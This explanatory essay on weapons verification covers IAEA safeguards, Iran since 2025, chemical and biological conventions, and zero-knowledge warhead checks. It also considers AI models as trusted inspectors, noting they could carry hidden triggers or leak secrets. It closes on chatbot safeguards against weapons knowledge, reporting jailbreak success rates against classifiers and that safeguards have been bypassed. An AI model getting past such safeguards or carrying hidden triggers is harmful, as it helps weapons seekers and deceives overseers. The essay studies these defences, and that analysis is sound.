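After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also secretly began a crash programme to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and correctly concluded that none was missing. Iraq hadn't yet removed any, so the check gave little indication of what it planned to do next.

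Twelve years later, governments made the opposite mistake. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at over 400 Iraqi sites and found no stocks of banned weapons. The United States and Britain took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, and invaded. American investigators searched the country for more than a year and found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the 1990s. After 1991, governments had reason to distrust a report that found no weapons, and they had not agreed how many empty sites would change their minds.

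### The Additional Protocol

The discovery in Iraq led the IAEA to start a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it produced the Model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Countries that sign it must also report on things like nuclear research, the manufacture of certain equipment, and exports. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because tiny particles of uranium can show what people did in a room years earlier.

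The protocol bars the agency from checking the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors need a reason for most visits. A country that says it can't let them into a place must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol.

For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for declared material. The stronger conclusion means that inspectors found no sign of anything undeclared after looking at all the information they had. Unlike the sampling of drums, it doesn't come with a detection probability.

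Inspectors also spend little time at each facility. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in the previous year at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per facility, and the agency's count includes travel and rest.

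### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the best-documented current case, and it involves both declared and undeclared material. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but applied it only voluntarily, and stopped doing so in February 2021. Centrifuges are the machines that enrich uranium, and by November 2024 the agency no longer knew how many Iran had made, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran signals willingness to halt stockpile expansion, Grossi says*. A hidden enrichment plant would need centrifuges, so not knowing the number made it harder to rule one out.

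The IAEA wrote *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) after governments on its board asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared material. It concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three places, mostly connected to work that ended in the early 2000s. In 2019, inspectors had found uranium particles at one of them, a warehouse near Tehran, after Israel publicly pointed to the building.

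On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped all checks in Iran when the attacks began. It estimated that on the eve of the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Some inspections resumed later that year, and in November the IAEA (2025) announced that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and access is now much worse. As of November 2026, inspectors' only recent visits had been to the Bushehr power plant, and the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to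 the Security Council in September.

Iran declared an enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, but inspectors don't know where it is. They were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Weiss (2026) writes in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. Satellites have recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels, but inspectors can't tell whether the plant contains nuclear material.

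None of this proves that Iran has moved its uranium towards a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) says that a failure to verify is a gap in the controls, not evidence of diversion, and that the 440.9 kg is an estimate for June 2025, not a current figure. Grossi has also said there is no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants. But he told governments on 18 November that the agency had been unable to track the uranium continuously for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the same week that inspectors wouldn't see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

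An overseer with the power to enter any building wouldn't have to wait for permission as the IAEA does. But if it used force against everyone it suspected, it could lose track of the material it was trying to control. Before the attacks on Iran, inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium the country had and where it was, but afterwards they didn't.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They verified that members destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

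The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a search for undeclared weapons at any place in another member's territory. The accused country can't refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council votes to stop it. In almost thirty years, no member has demanded one. A government that did would risk a counter-demand and might have to reveal how it knew where to look. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country would look innocent.

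Members have had reason to use it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries destroyed. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a panel of UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 further sites might have been part of the chemical weapons programme, several times the number Syria had declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

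An overseer would have no diplomatic relations to protect, so fear of a counter-demand wouldn't hold it back. It could still act on a tip that turned out to be wrong.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a founding member, then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how big it was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. Members started discussing verification again in 2022, but as of late 2026 the convention still has no way to check compliance.

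Counting material is little help in finding biological weapons. There can't be a significant quantity for a weapon that copies itself, and a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. The nearest thing to material accounting was in Iraq in 1995, when UN inspectors worked out that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. The method worked because the programme was so large, and an individual with one freezer would never show up in import figures.

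### The inspection game

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation if the risk of getting caught puts people off trying. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, and the simplest version needs only three numbers. Let b be what a violator gains if nobody catches him, c what he loses if somebody does, and p the detection probability. On average, cheating brings him (1 − p)b − pc. This is negative, so he does better by obeying the rule, whenever

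p > b/(b + c)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a detection probability of just over 10% is enough to deter a violation. The agency's 90% standard for drums deters anyone whose gain is less than nine times the penalty, while the 20% standard deters only those whose gain is less than a quarter of the penalty.

A violator can choose where to cheat, and will compare the risk of being caught at the declared store with the risk at a hidden site. If inspectors would catch him 90% of the time at the store but only 20% of the time elsewhere, he is deterred only by the 20% risk. Nobody can calculate the risk at a hidden site from a sampling formula, so the violator has to guess it, and an optimistic one may guess too low.

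The rule can't be met for someone who doesn't care about punishment, because c is then zero, b/(b + c) equals 1, and no detection probability can be greater than 1. Unless detection is certain, he still expects to gain by trying. If he stays free after being caught, he can try again, and at 90% detection he would succeed about once in every ten attempts.

People like this make up Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The formula also assumes that the inspectors catch the violator before the explosion.

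So the inspection game applies better to governments, which usually want to survive, than to the overseer's worst applicants. For those applicants, the relevant number is the intervention margin.

### What an AI could add

AI could most easily improve inspections at declared sites. Inspectors sample because their time is limited. The IAEA has well over a thousand cameras in nuclear facilities, and people have to review the footage. An AI that constantly watched every camera and sensor could check every item every hour, which would make the sampling formula unnecessary and shorten the delay from a month to minutes. The agency has been testing software that picks out the relevant images, but few figures from working inspections are available, and the software may miss things.

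Better measurements exist for related tasks. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that their software for the test-ban treaty's seismic network missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri used image-recognition software to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. With its help, people finished the search in 42 minutes instead of 60 hours, with about the same accuracy, roughly 90%.

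Both tasks had plenty of known examples to learn from, but very few secret weapons plants are known, and whoever builds the next one will try to disguise it. Searching the whole world also brings back the base-rate problem. If software checked each of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce about 149,000 false alarms. At one day per visit, the IAEA's inspectors would need more than ten years to check them all. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, the visits would take about a tenth of the inspectors' year, so accuracy on ordinary places matters at least as much as the ability to spot a suspicious one. Better software also wouldn't let satellites see into the tunnels at Isfahan.

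Trade records might be more revealing, because a hidden plant needs unusual parts. In October 2003, American and British intelligence led to the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which had been hiding a nuclear programme from the IAEA. Libya gave up the programme two months later. An AI could compare millions of customs forms, company registers and shipping routes, and notice, for example, that a firm claiming to make dairy equipment is buying a metal that dairy equipment doesn't need. It would find fewer clues if a country made the parts itself, and none if somebody grew a microbe from a small sample.

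Many of the most important leads have come from people, including defectors from Iraq and the Soviet Union. Researchers planning how to verify limits on AI development, where the hidden item would be a data centre, also separate declared uses from undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence alongside monitoring of the chips, and treats satellite images as a weaker supplement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also track supply chains and electricity use and allow challenge inspections. An AI could help with each of these methods, but defectors and whistleblowers would still have to choose to come forward.

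President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would develop an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. He didn't explain how it would work. It would have to distinguish a weapons laboratory from many thousands of ordinary ones, and other governments would have to trust a system built by a rival.

### Watching everybody

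Bostrom proposes finding easily made weapons by watching people instead of places. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing with their hands and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the recording to an official, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors, which would include most buildings and cars.

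He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could be watched continuously for less than 1% of world economic output. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, that is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the system could save money, because it would prevent most crime and cut spending on police, courts and prisons. But the $140 is an assumption about future prices, and he gives no evidence that the AI would be accurate enough.

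The cost of human staff depends on that accuracy. If the AI wrongly flagged each person once a month, and an official needed ten minutes to check each case, the work would take about nine million full-time officials. That might be affordable, but they would have to check about 100 billion false alarms a year to find a handful of real plots.

A bigger problem than the system's price is that the governments that ran the secret programmes in Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union would also have run the tags in their own countries. Bostrom accepts that surveillance within countries doesn't solve conflicts between them, and argues that some threats would also need much stronger global governance. He thinks that if a single attack could kill billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens because of a constitutional right to privacy could be like a failed state that shelters terrorists.

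Bostrom mentions some protections for privacy, such as blurring intimate parts of the body and hiding names and faces until an investigation needs them. He also warns that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, that a majority could use it to force its opinions on everyone else, and that people who believed everything they did was on record might stop saying anything unusual. There is some evidence of this last effect under much weaker surveillance. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell by 20% or more after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the American government was collecting.

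Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He warns that such a system would take many years to build, so a government that waited until a dangerous invention appeared might be too late. That is a real difficulty, but avoiding it would mean building an extremely intrusive system before anyone knows whether it is necessary.

Governments also object on privacy grounds. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which had long accused the inspectors of spying. Countries that expect spying will admit fewer inspectors, and those with nuclear weapons also need to keep their weapon designs secret.

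An overseer can reasonably ask the applicant to accept cameras on her ranch, because she wants something dangerous and can withdraw her request. The search for undeclared weapons affects everyone else, including people who have never wanted a weapon. How intrusive the search has to be depends on the weapon. The core of a nuclear device is so hard to make that the overseer could concentrate on mines, reactors, enrichment plants and the trade that supplies them, and leave most people alone. If anyone could grow a deadly pathogen in a kitchen, the overseer would have to monitor private homes.

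## Inspecting a weapon without learning its design

Even if a search found no hidden weapons, the applicant's neighbours would still have to check that the one she declared was the standard device she had permission to keep, with no core inside, and not something larger in the same casing. The surest way is to open it or take a detailed X-ray, but anyone who did that would also learn a good deal about how to build one. The overseer could look inside for them, but then they would have to trust what it told them.

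Governments face the same problem when they inspect each other's weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers also keep their designs secret from each other. Even a measurement taken from outside can reveal a lot about a weapon. In July 1989, American scientists held a gamma-ray detector above a missile tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and, from a short measurement, identified the plutonium and uranium in the warhead below.

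Arms treaties have mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this no longer works if a treaty covers warheads in storage, because inspectors would have to count the warheads themselves. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, so for now no treaty requires those two countries to solve the problem.

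### Two missiles that looked alike

Inspectors sometimes need only a very crude measurement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside. An American inspector at a base that had switched to the SS-25 couldn't tell by eye whether a closed launch canister held the banned missile.

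The two governments agreed on a neutron detector that inspectors could use outside the canister. Three warheads side by side give off a different pattern of neutrons than a single warhead does, so the inspectors could tell the missiles apart without learning how either type of warhead worked.

This was enough because the question was simple. The detector wouldn't have shown whether the single warhead was genuine, or whether somebody had removed part of its material. Still, New START inspectors also used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. The neighbours could do the same with the applicant's device while the overseer keeps the core. On the day of a test, when the core is inside the device, they would need a better method.

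### Attributes, templates and the box between them

Until recently, researchers had two main ways of checking a real warhead. In an attribute check, the two sides agree on a few properties that any such warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and an instrument checks for them. In a template check, the instrument takes a detailed "fingerprint" of the object and compares it with that of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

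Attribute checks don't need a secret reference object, so governments have preferred them. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA developed a system that checked for plutonium, a minimum mass of it and limits on its isotopes, but they never put it into use. Glaser and colleagues explain that an owner who knows the thresholds also knows which cheats will pass. A lump of plutonium in a can would count as a warhead if it met them. A template check is much harder to fool and can distinguish one type of warhead from another, but the fingerprint it relies on is secret.

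Both methods therefore need an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it and shows only a green or a red light. In August 2000 American officials demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos on a real plutonium weapon component.

The owner has to be sure that the box doesn't store or transmit what it measures. The inspector has to be sure that the owner hasn't rigged the box to turn green whatever it measures. The owner usually keeps the equipment between visits, so he has time to tamper with it. A random draw between identical sets of equipment, like the one in the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, would help. But once a box has measured a real warhead, the owner can't let the inspector take it home and dismantle it, because the secrets may still be inside.

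### Proving a match with marbles

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a system that never records the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers developed in the 1980s. Such a proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their everyday example uses marbles. Alice has two bags with 37 marbles in each. She wants to prove to Bob that the bags match, but she doesn't want him to know the number. In a simplified version, it goes like this:

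1. Out of Bob's sight, Alice fills two pairs of buckets. The buckets within a pair get the same large random number of marbles, say 5,212 each in one pair and 8,640 each in the other.
2. Bob picks a pair and counts it. If he picks the second, he finds 8,640 in both buckets.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts those buckets and finds 5,249 in each. The bags must match, but he can't work out that they held 37, because he never saw the 5,212.

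Suppose Alice is cheating and one bag holds only 30 marbles. The final counts will differ by seven unless she has put seven extra marbles in one of the buckets beforehand. If she rigs one pair, Bob has an even chance of counting it and catching her, and if she rigs both, he is certain to catch her. So at best she gets through a round half the time. If they repeat the test with fresh buckets each time, her chance of getting through 20 rounds is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

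In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves an X-ray-like picture on a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly exposes the detectors to the negative of the picture a genuine warhead would give. If the object is genuine, the negative and the picture add up to the same count on every detector, and both sides know in advance what that count should be. The inspector learns that the object matches without learning anything about its shape.

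A cheat could prepare a negative that fits his fake. He must therefore bring two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which goes behind the item being tested and which behind the reference warhead. The cheat has an even chance that the rigged set ends up behind the fake. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, though five rounds at even odds give nearly 97%.

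Real measurements also make mistakes. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out that a cheat's best chance of passing a round is

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of objects, including the reference, and β is the chance that the measurement misses a mismatch. With two objects and a perfect instrument, this is 1/2. If the instrument misses one mismatch in ten, it is 0.55, and 20 rounds leave the cheat about one chance in 156,000.

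Repetition can also hurt honest owners. If random noise makes a genuine warhead fail one round in 20, it has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 rounds. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing to add up all the measurements before judging them.

### Problems with the reference warhead

Soon after the proposal appeared, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed it in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice, but thought the comparison with cryptography "breaks down quickly". A computer can repeat a test thousands of times, but each neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, so they doubted that anyone could do many more than a few dozen per warhead.

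Their more basic objection was that a match proves only that the objects are alike. Identical empty containers would all match. The inspector needs at least one warhead that he has another reason to believe is real, and somebody has to guard it between visits so that nobody swaps it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested taking one from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

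The overseer in this case would supply every device from its own stock, so the neighbours could easily confirm that the devices match without learning what they are. If the overseer was going to carry out a test anyway, the neighbours could use it to find out. The overseer would present ten devices, and once the neighbours had confirmed that all ten match, they would choose one at random for it to explode underground. Their own seismometers would give a rough yield for that device, and the same estimate would apply to the other nine.

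A failed test also leaks information, because when the object and the negative don't fit, whatever is left over shows part of the secret picture. Philippe and colleagues think this deters cheating, since a cheat risks exposing their own design. But an honest owner runs the same risk if the object is slightly out of position, and Marleau and colleagues warn that small errors could add up over many passed tests. In the worst case, if the neutron beam never came on, the inspector would see the entire negative. They suggest shuffling the readings so that nobody knows which detector each came from, though they weren't sure this would hide everything.

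They also noticed that a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who checks it, since anybody else might suspect that the prover and the checker had faked the record. That is an advantage in cryptography, but in arms control both sides usually want to convince everybody else. If one neighbour made the random choices, the others would have to trust him, so they might prefer to draw lots together in public.

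### What laboratories have tested

The Princeton proposal began as a computer simulation, and *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, the 2014 *Nature* article that made it widely known, also reported calculations. The first physical demonstration came two years later, when Philippe and colleagues used five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. Their detectors were tubes of gel full of droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with.

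The researchers tested one matching arrangement of cubes and four altered ones. The matching arrangement gave a blank result, apart from random noise. Three of the altered arrangements were unmistakably different. In the fourth, the researchers had replaced a single steel cube with an aluminium one, and a genuine object would give the same result about 1.3% of the time. Whether this counts as catching the cheat depends on the threshold the two sides have agreed on. The experiment used one beam energy and viewed the object from one side, and the team said the method still needed testing with nuclear materials.

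Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took another route, using the energies at which particular atomic nuclei absorb or emit radiation. This makes it harder to replace one material with another that casts a similar shadow. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes one of them, R. Scott Kemp, calling it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system for disarmament treaties". He was describing a design, and an experiment followed in 2017, again without a real warhead. In 2019, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* combined measurements of a real neutron beam with a simulated weapon core.

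Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) went further towards practical use in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. Their system needs no beam because it forms an image from the neutrons the object gives off. It correctly accepted a matching object and rejected one that didn't match. The team also worked on the procedures a nuclear facility would require before letting the equipment in.

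As of late 2026, nobody has published a zero-knowledge test on a real warhead. Two warheads of the same type may differ slightly because of how they were made or have aged, and these differences might cause a sensitive instrument to give a false sign of cheating, or the instrument might reveal them to the inspector. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) lists this variation among the questions that need more research. In the experiments, researchers also assumed that inspectors would follow the rules. Nobody has reported a trial in which a hostile team tried to fool the system or steal secrets through it.

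Chinese researchers have tried to do without the reference warhead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on simulated measurements to recognise a genuine warhead of a type it had no template for. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the project had completed only its first step, and the team wouldn't publish its warhead data. Other countries therefore can't check how well the network works, or whether it has learned to accept objects that aren't genuine warheads.

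### An AI inspector that forgets

A physical comparison can only establish that two objects are alike. An AI model that could see everything might answer a vaguer question, such as whether the applicant's device is what her permit describes and nothing more. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2025) suggest in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that a model could act as a trusted third party. The paper doesn't discuss weapons, but in one of its examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely, and the company wants to keep its code private. The two agree on a model, a fixed instruction and two permitted answers, YES and NO. The model reads the code, gives its answer and keeps nothing.

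They set three conditions. The model must have no memory of what it has seen, information must leave only by the agreed route in a way that users can verify, and the model must be trustworthy and capable enough for the job. They imagine building the model into a chip that both sides check by X-ray against the blueprints. The chip would sit in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and the users would erase its working memory and cut the power after each use. In early 2025 they considered all three conditions only partly achievable.

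If the object is a weapon, the owner and the inspector have to believe different things:

| Part | What the owner has to believe | What the inspector has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | They send their readings only to the model | The readings come from this weapon, not from a recording |
| Model | Very little, if the output is strictly limited | It can recognise a disguised weapon, and has no hidden trigger that makes it answer yes |
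| Hardware | It forgets everything and gives off no stray signals | It runs the agreed model, not a program that always says yes |
| Output | Only the agreed number of yes or no answers ever comes out | Nobody changes the answer on its way out |

If only one yes-or-no answer can leave the box, the inspector could supply the model, and the owner would lose little even if the model was dishonest. A dishonest model could reveal one fact about the design, for example by answering no if a certain part was present. But a genuine device should always get a yes, so the owner would notice an unexplained no.

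The number of answers matters much more. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so an inspector who could choose 20 new questions could learn a great deal. The two sides would have to agree in advance on the question and how many times the inspector may ask it. They would also have to make every answer take the same time, because if the model took longer on some designs than others, its response time would reveal something about the design.

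Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system of this general kind for text. They ran small language models in a secure enclave, a part of a chip that other software on the computer can't read. Even in the enclave, undefended models revealed secrets from about half the time to every time when an attacker asked questions designed to extract them, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, and had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The leak rate fell to 5% or less.

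A 3% leak rate may be good enough for medical notes, but it gives an attacker who tries 20 times a 46% chance of learning something. A system that could answer only yes or no would leak much less per question than one that writes sentences. Duddu and He also stress that their guarantees come from experiments, not proofs.

Duddu and He's enclave signs a statement of which model ran and on what input. The statement includes a random number chosen by the person checking, so nobody can reuse an old one. This protects against a rigged program if the chip's signing key stays secret. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that measure things like power use from outside. Chinese and American inspectors would hardly trust each other's chips on those terms. Baker and colleagues, who studied the same problem for agreements on AI development, list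 untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges. They propose devices that both sides have vetted, but much of that technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested against attack.

The AI inspector is therefore still an information barrier, though one that makes better judgments. The old worries about the box remain, and using an AI adds new ones. Anybody with a suitable detector could check whether a canister gave off the neutron pattern of one warhead or three. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable check exists for AI systems, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network aren't mature enough for experts to accept their results as conclusive. An owner with a copy of the model could also experiment on it in private until he found a disguise that fooled it.

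A partial remedy is to have the model write a checking program instead of judging the weapon directly. Shumailov and colleagues asked a now-outdated Gemini model to check solutions to a colouring puzzle. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the check more often than that. Both sides can read and test a program before giving it any secrets. However, this works only for questions precise enough to put into code, and the appeal of using an AI was that it could handle vaguer ones.

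### Provably beneficial surveillance

The same arrangement could be used to monitor people as well as weapons. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a landlord who wants to know whether tenants are damaging his business property. At the end of each day, a model processes the camera recordings and can report only whether the damage is severe. If dangerous pathogens ever became easy to grow at home, an overseer could put a similar system in kitchens and laboratories and have it report only on weapons.

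In his notes on Bostrom's paper, Nielsen sketched the aim of such a system, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", as an alternative to the High-tech Panopticon. It would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as much liberty as they have now, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to do most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they apply and practical safeguards elsewhere, because he thinks it is impossible to prove an entire real-world system mathematically.

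He thinks it is worth trying for two reasons. First, firms like Apple know far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about an average citizen, yet they seem to have done much less harm than he would have expected. Second, most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, no competition and few people inside with different motives, so their designers have left obvious improvements untried. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when designers put users first.

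Nielsen gives no design and is hesitant about the idea. He suspects there are other ways out of a vulnerable world. He also argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and he counts this in favour of surveillance because a single system can prevent disasters everywhere. But if the monopoly started looking for political dissent instead of weapons, the cameras would already be in place and people could not go elsewhere. Signed statements like those Duddu and He use would reveal the change, but only if somebody outside the monopoly had the right to check them and the power to object.

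Erasing the evidence is also a bigger drawback here than in weapons inspections. If the model gives a doubtful answer about the applicant's device, the two sides can measure the device again. If it wrongly reports that a man was growing a pathogen in his kitchen and has already deleted the recording, he has lost the best evidence that he was making yoghurt. The system could keep a sealed copy for appeals, but then the record that everyone wanted erased would still exist.

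## Limits on weapons knowledge that AI systems enforce today

Several AI companies already run systems that monitor conversations for people trying to learn how to make weapons, though nobody has built one that monitors kitchens for pathogens. These systems aren't overseers, and they restrict only knowledge, one of the six kinds of access. But they apply their rules to hundreds of millions of people, mostly without human review, and have done so long enough that companies have published some of their error rates.

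### How the layers work

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing an enormous amount of text. Some of that text is about biology and chemistry, so a model may have picked up knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon. Developers use several safeguards to keep the model from passing it on:

1. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests.
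2. Separate, smaller programs called classifiers read the user's request and the model's answer, and block either one if it looks like weapons work.
3. The company looks for suspicious behaviour across a whole account, and can close the account.
4. Researchers with a good reason can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.
5. The company keeps its most capable biology models for approved organisations.

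*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes classifiers trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic tested a model with about 10,000 machine-written attempts to get dangerous answers out of it. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. If the attempts were independent, somebody who made 16 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the classifiers. Account checks help because 16 attempts in a row are much easier to notice than one.

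The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations (19 conversations) and increased the computing needed by 23.7%. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,800 extra refusals. If ten of those million conversations were real attempts at weapons work, only about one in 380 blocked conversations would be dangerous, even if the classifiers caught all ten. An overseer screening owners has the same base-rate problem, though a wrongly blocked conversation usually only annoys a harmless person.

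*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that these costs had limited the use of Anthropic's first system. In the new version, a check that needs little computing power reads every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that needs more. The new version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and none of the people Anthropic asked to attack it found a single method that consistently drew detailed answers to all the test questions. People have nevertheless bypassed safeguards of this kind, as Anthropic acknowledged when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026).

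Account checks can find people whom checks on single requests would miss. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording leaves open whether the scientists wanted a weapon. A company can tell little about intent from conversations alone, because a scientist trying to treat a disease might ask many of the same questions.

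Vetted access is meant for that scientist. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asks organisations for details about themselves and their planned work before it loosens the limits on its ordinary models, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. In April 2026 it announced a separate model for biology in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use the model since September. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further OpenAI programme for vetted developers and government partners who work on biological defence.

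### Thresholds for stronger safeguards

Developers apply their strictest safeguards only to some models. The largest developers have published thresholds for dangerous abilities and promised to add protection when a model reaches one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, which it reserves for models that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was that capable, though it hadn't established that it was.

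*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reason for the decision was a set of trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with Claude's help. It also notes that studies of this kind had used only eight to ten participants. In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar judgement about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and other software. It treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

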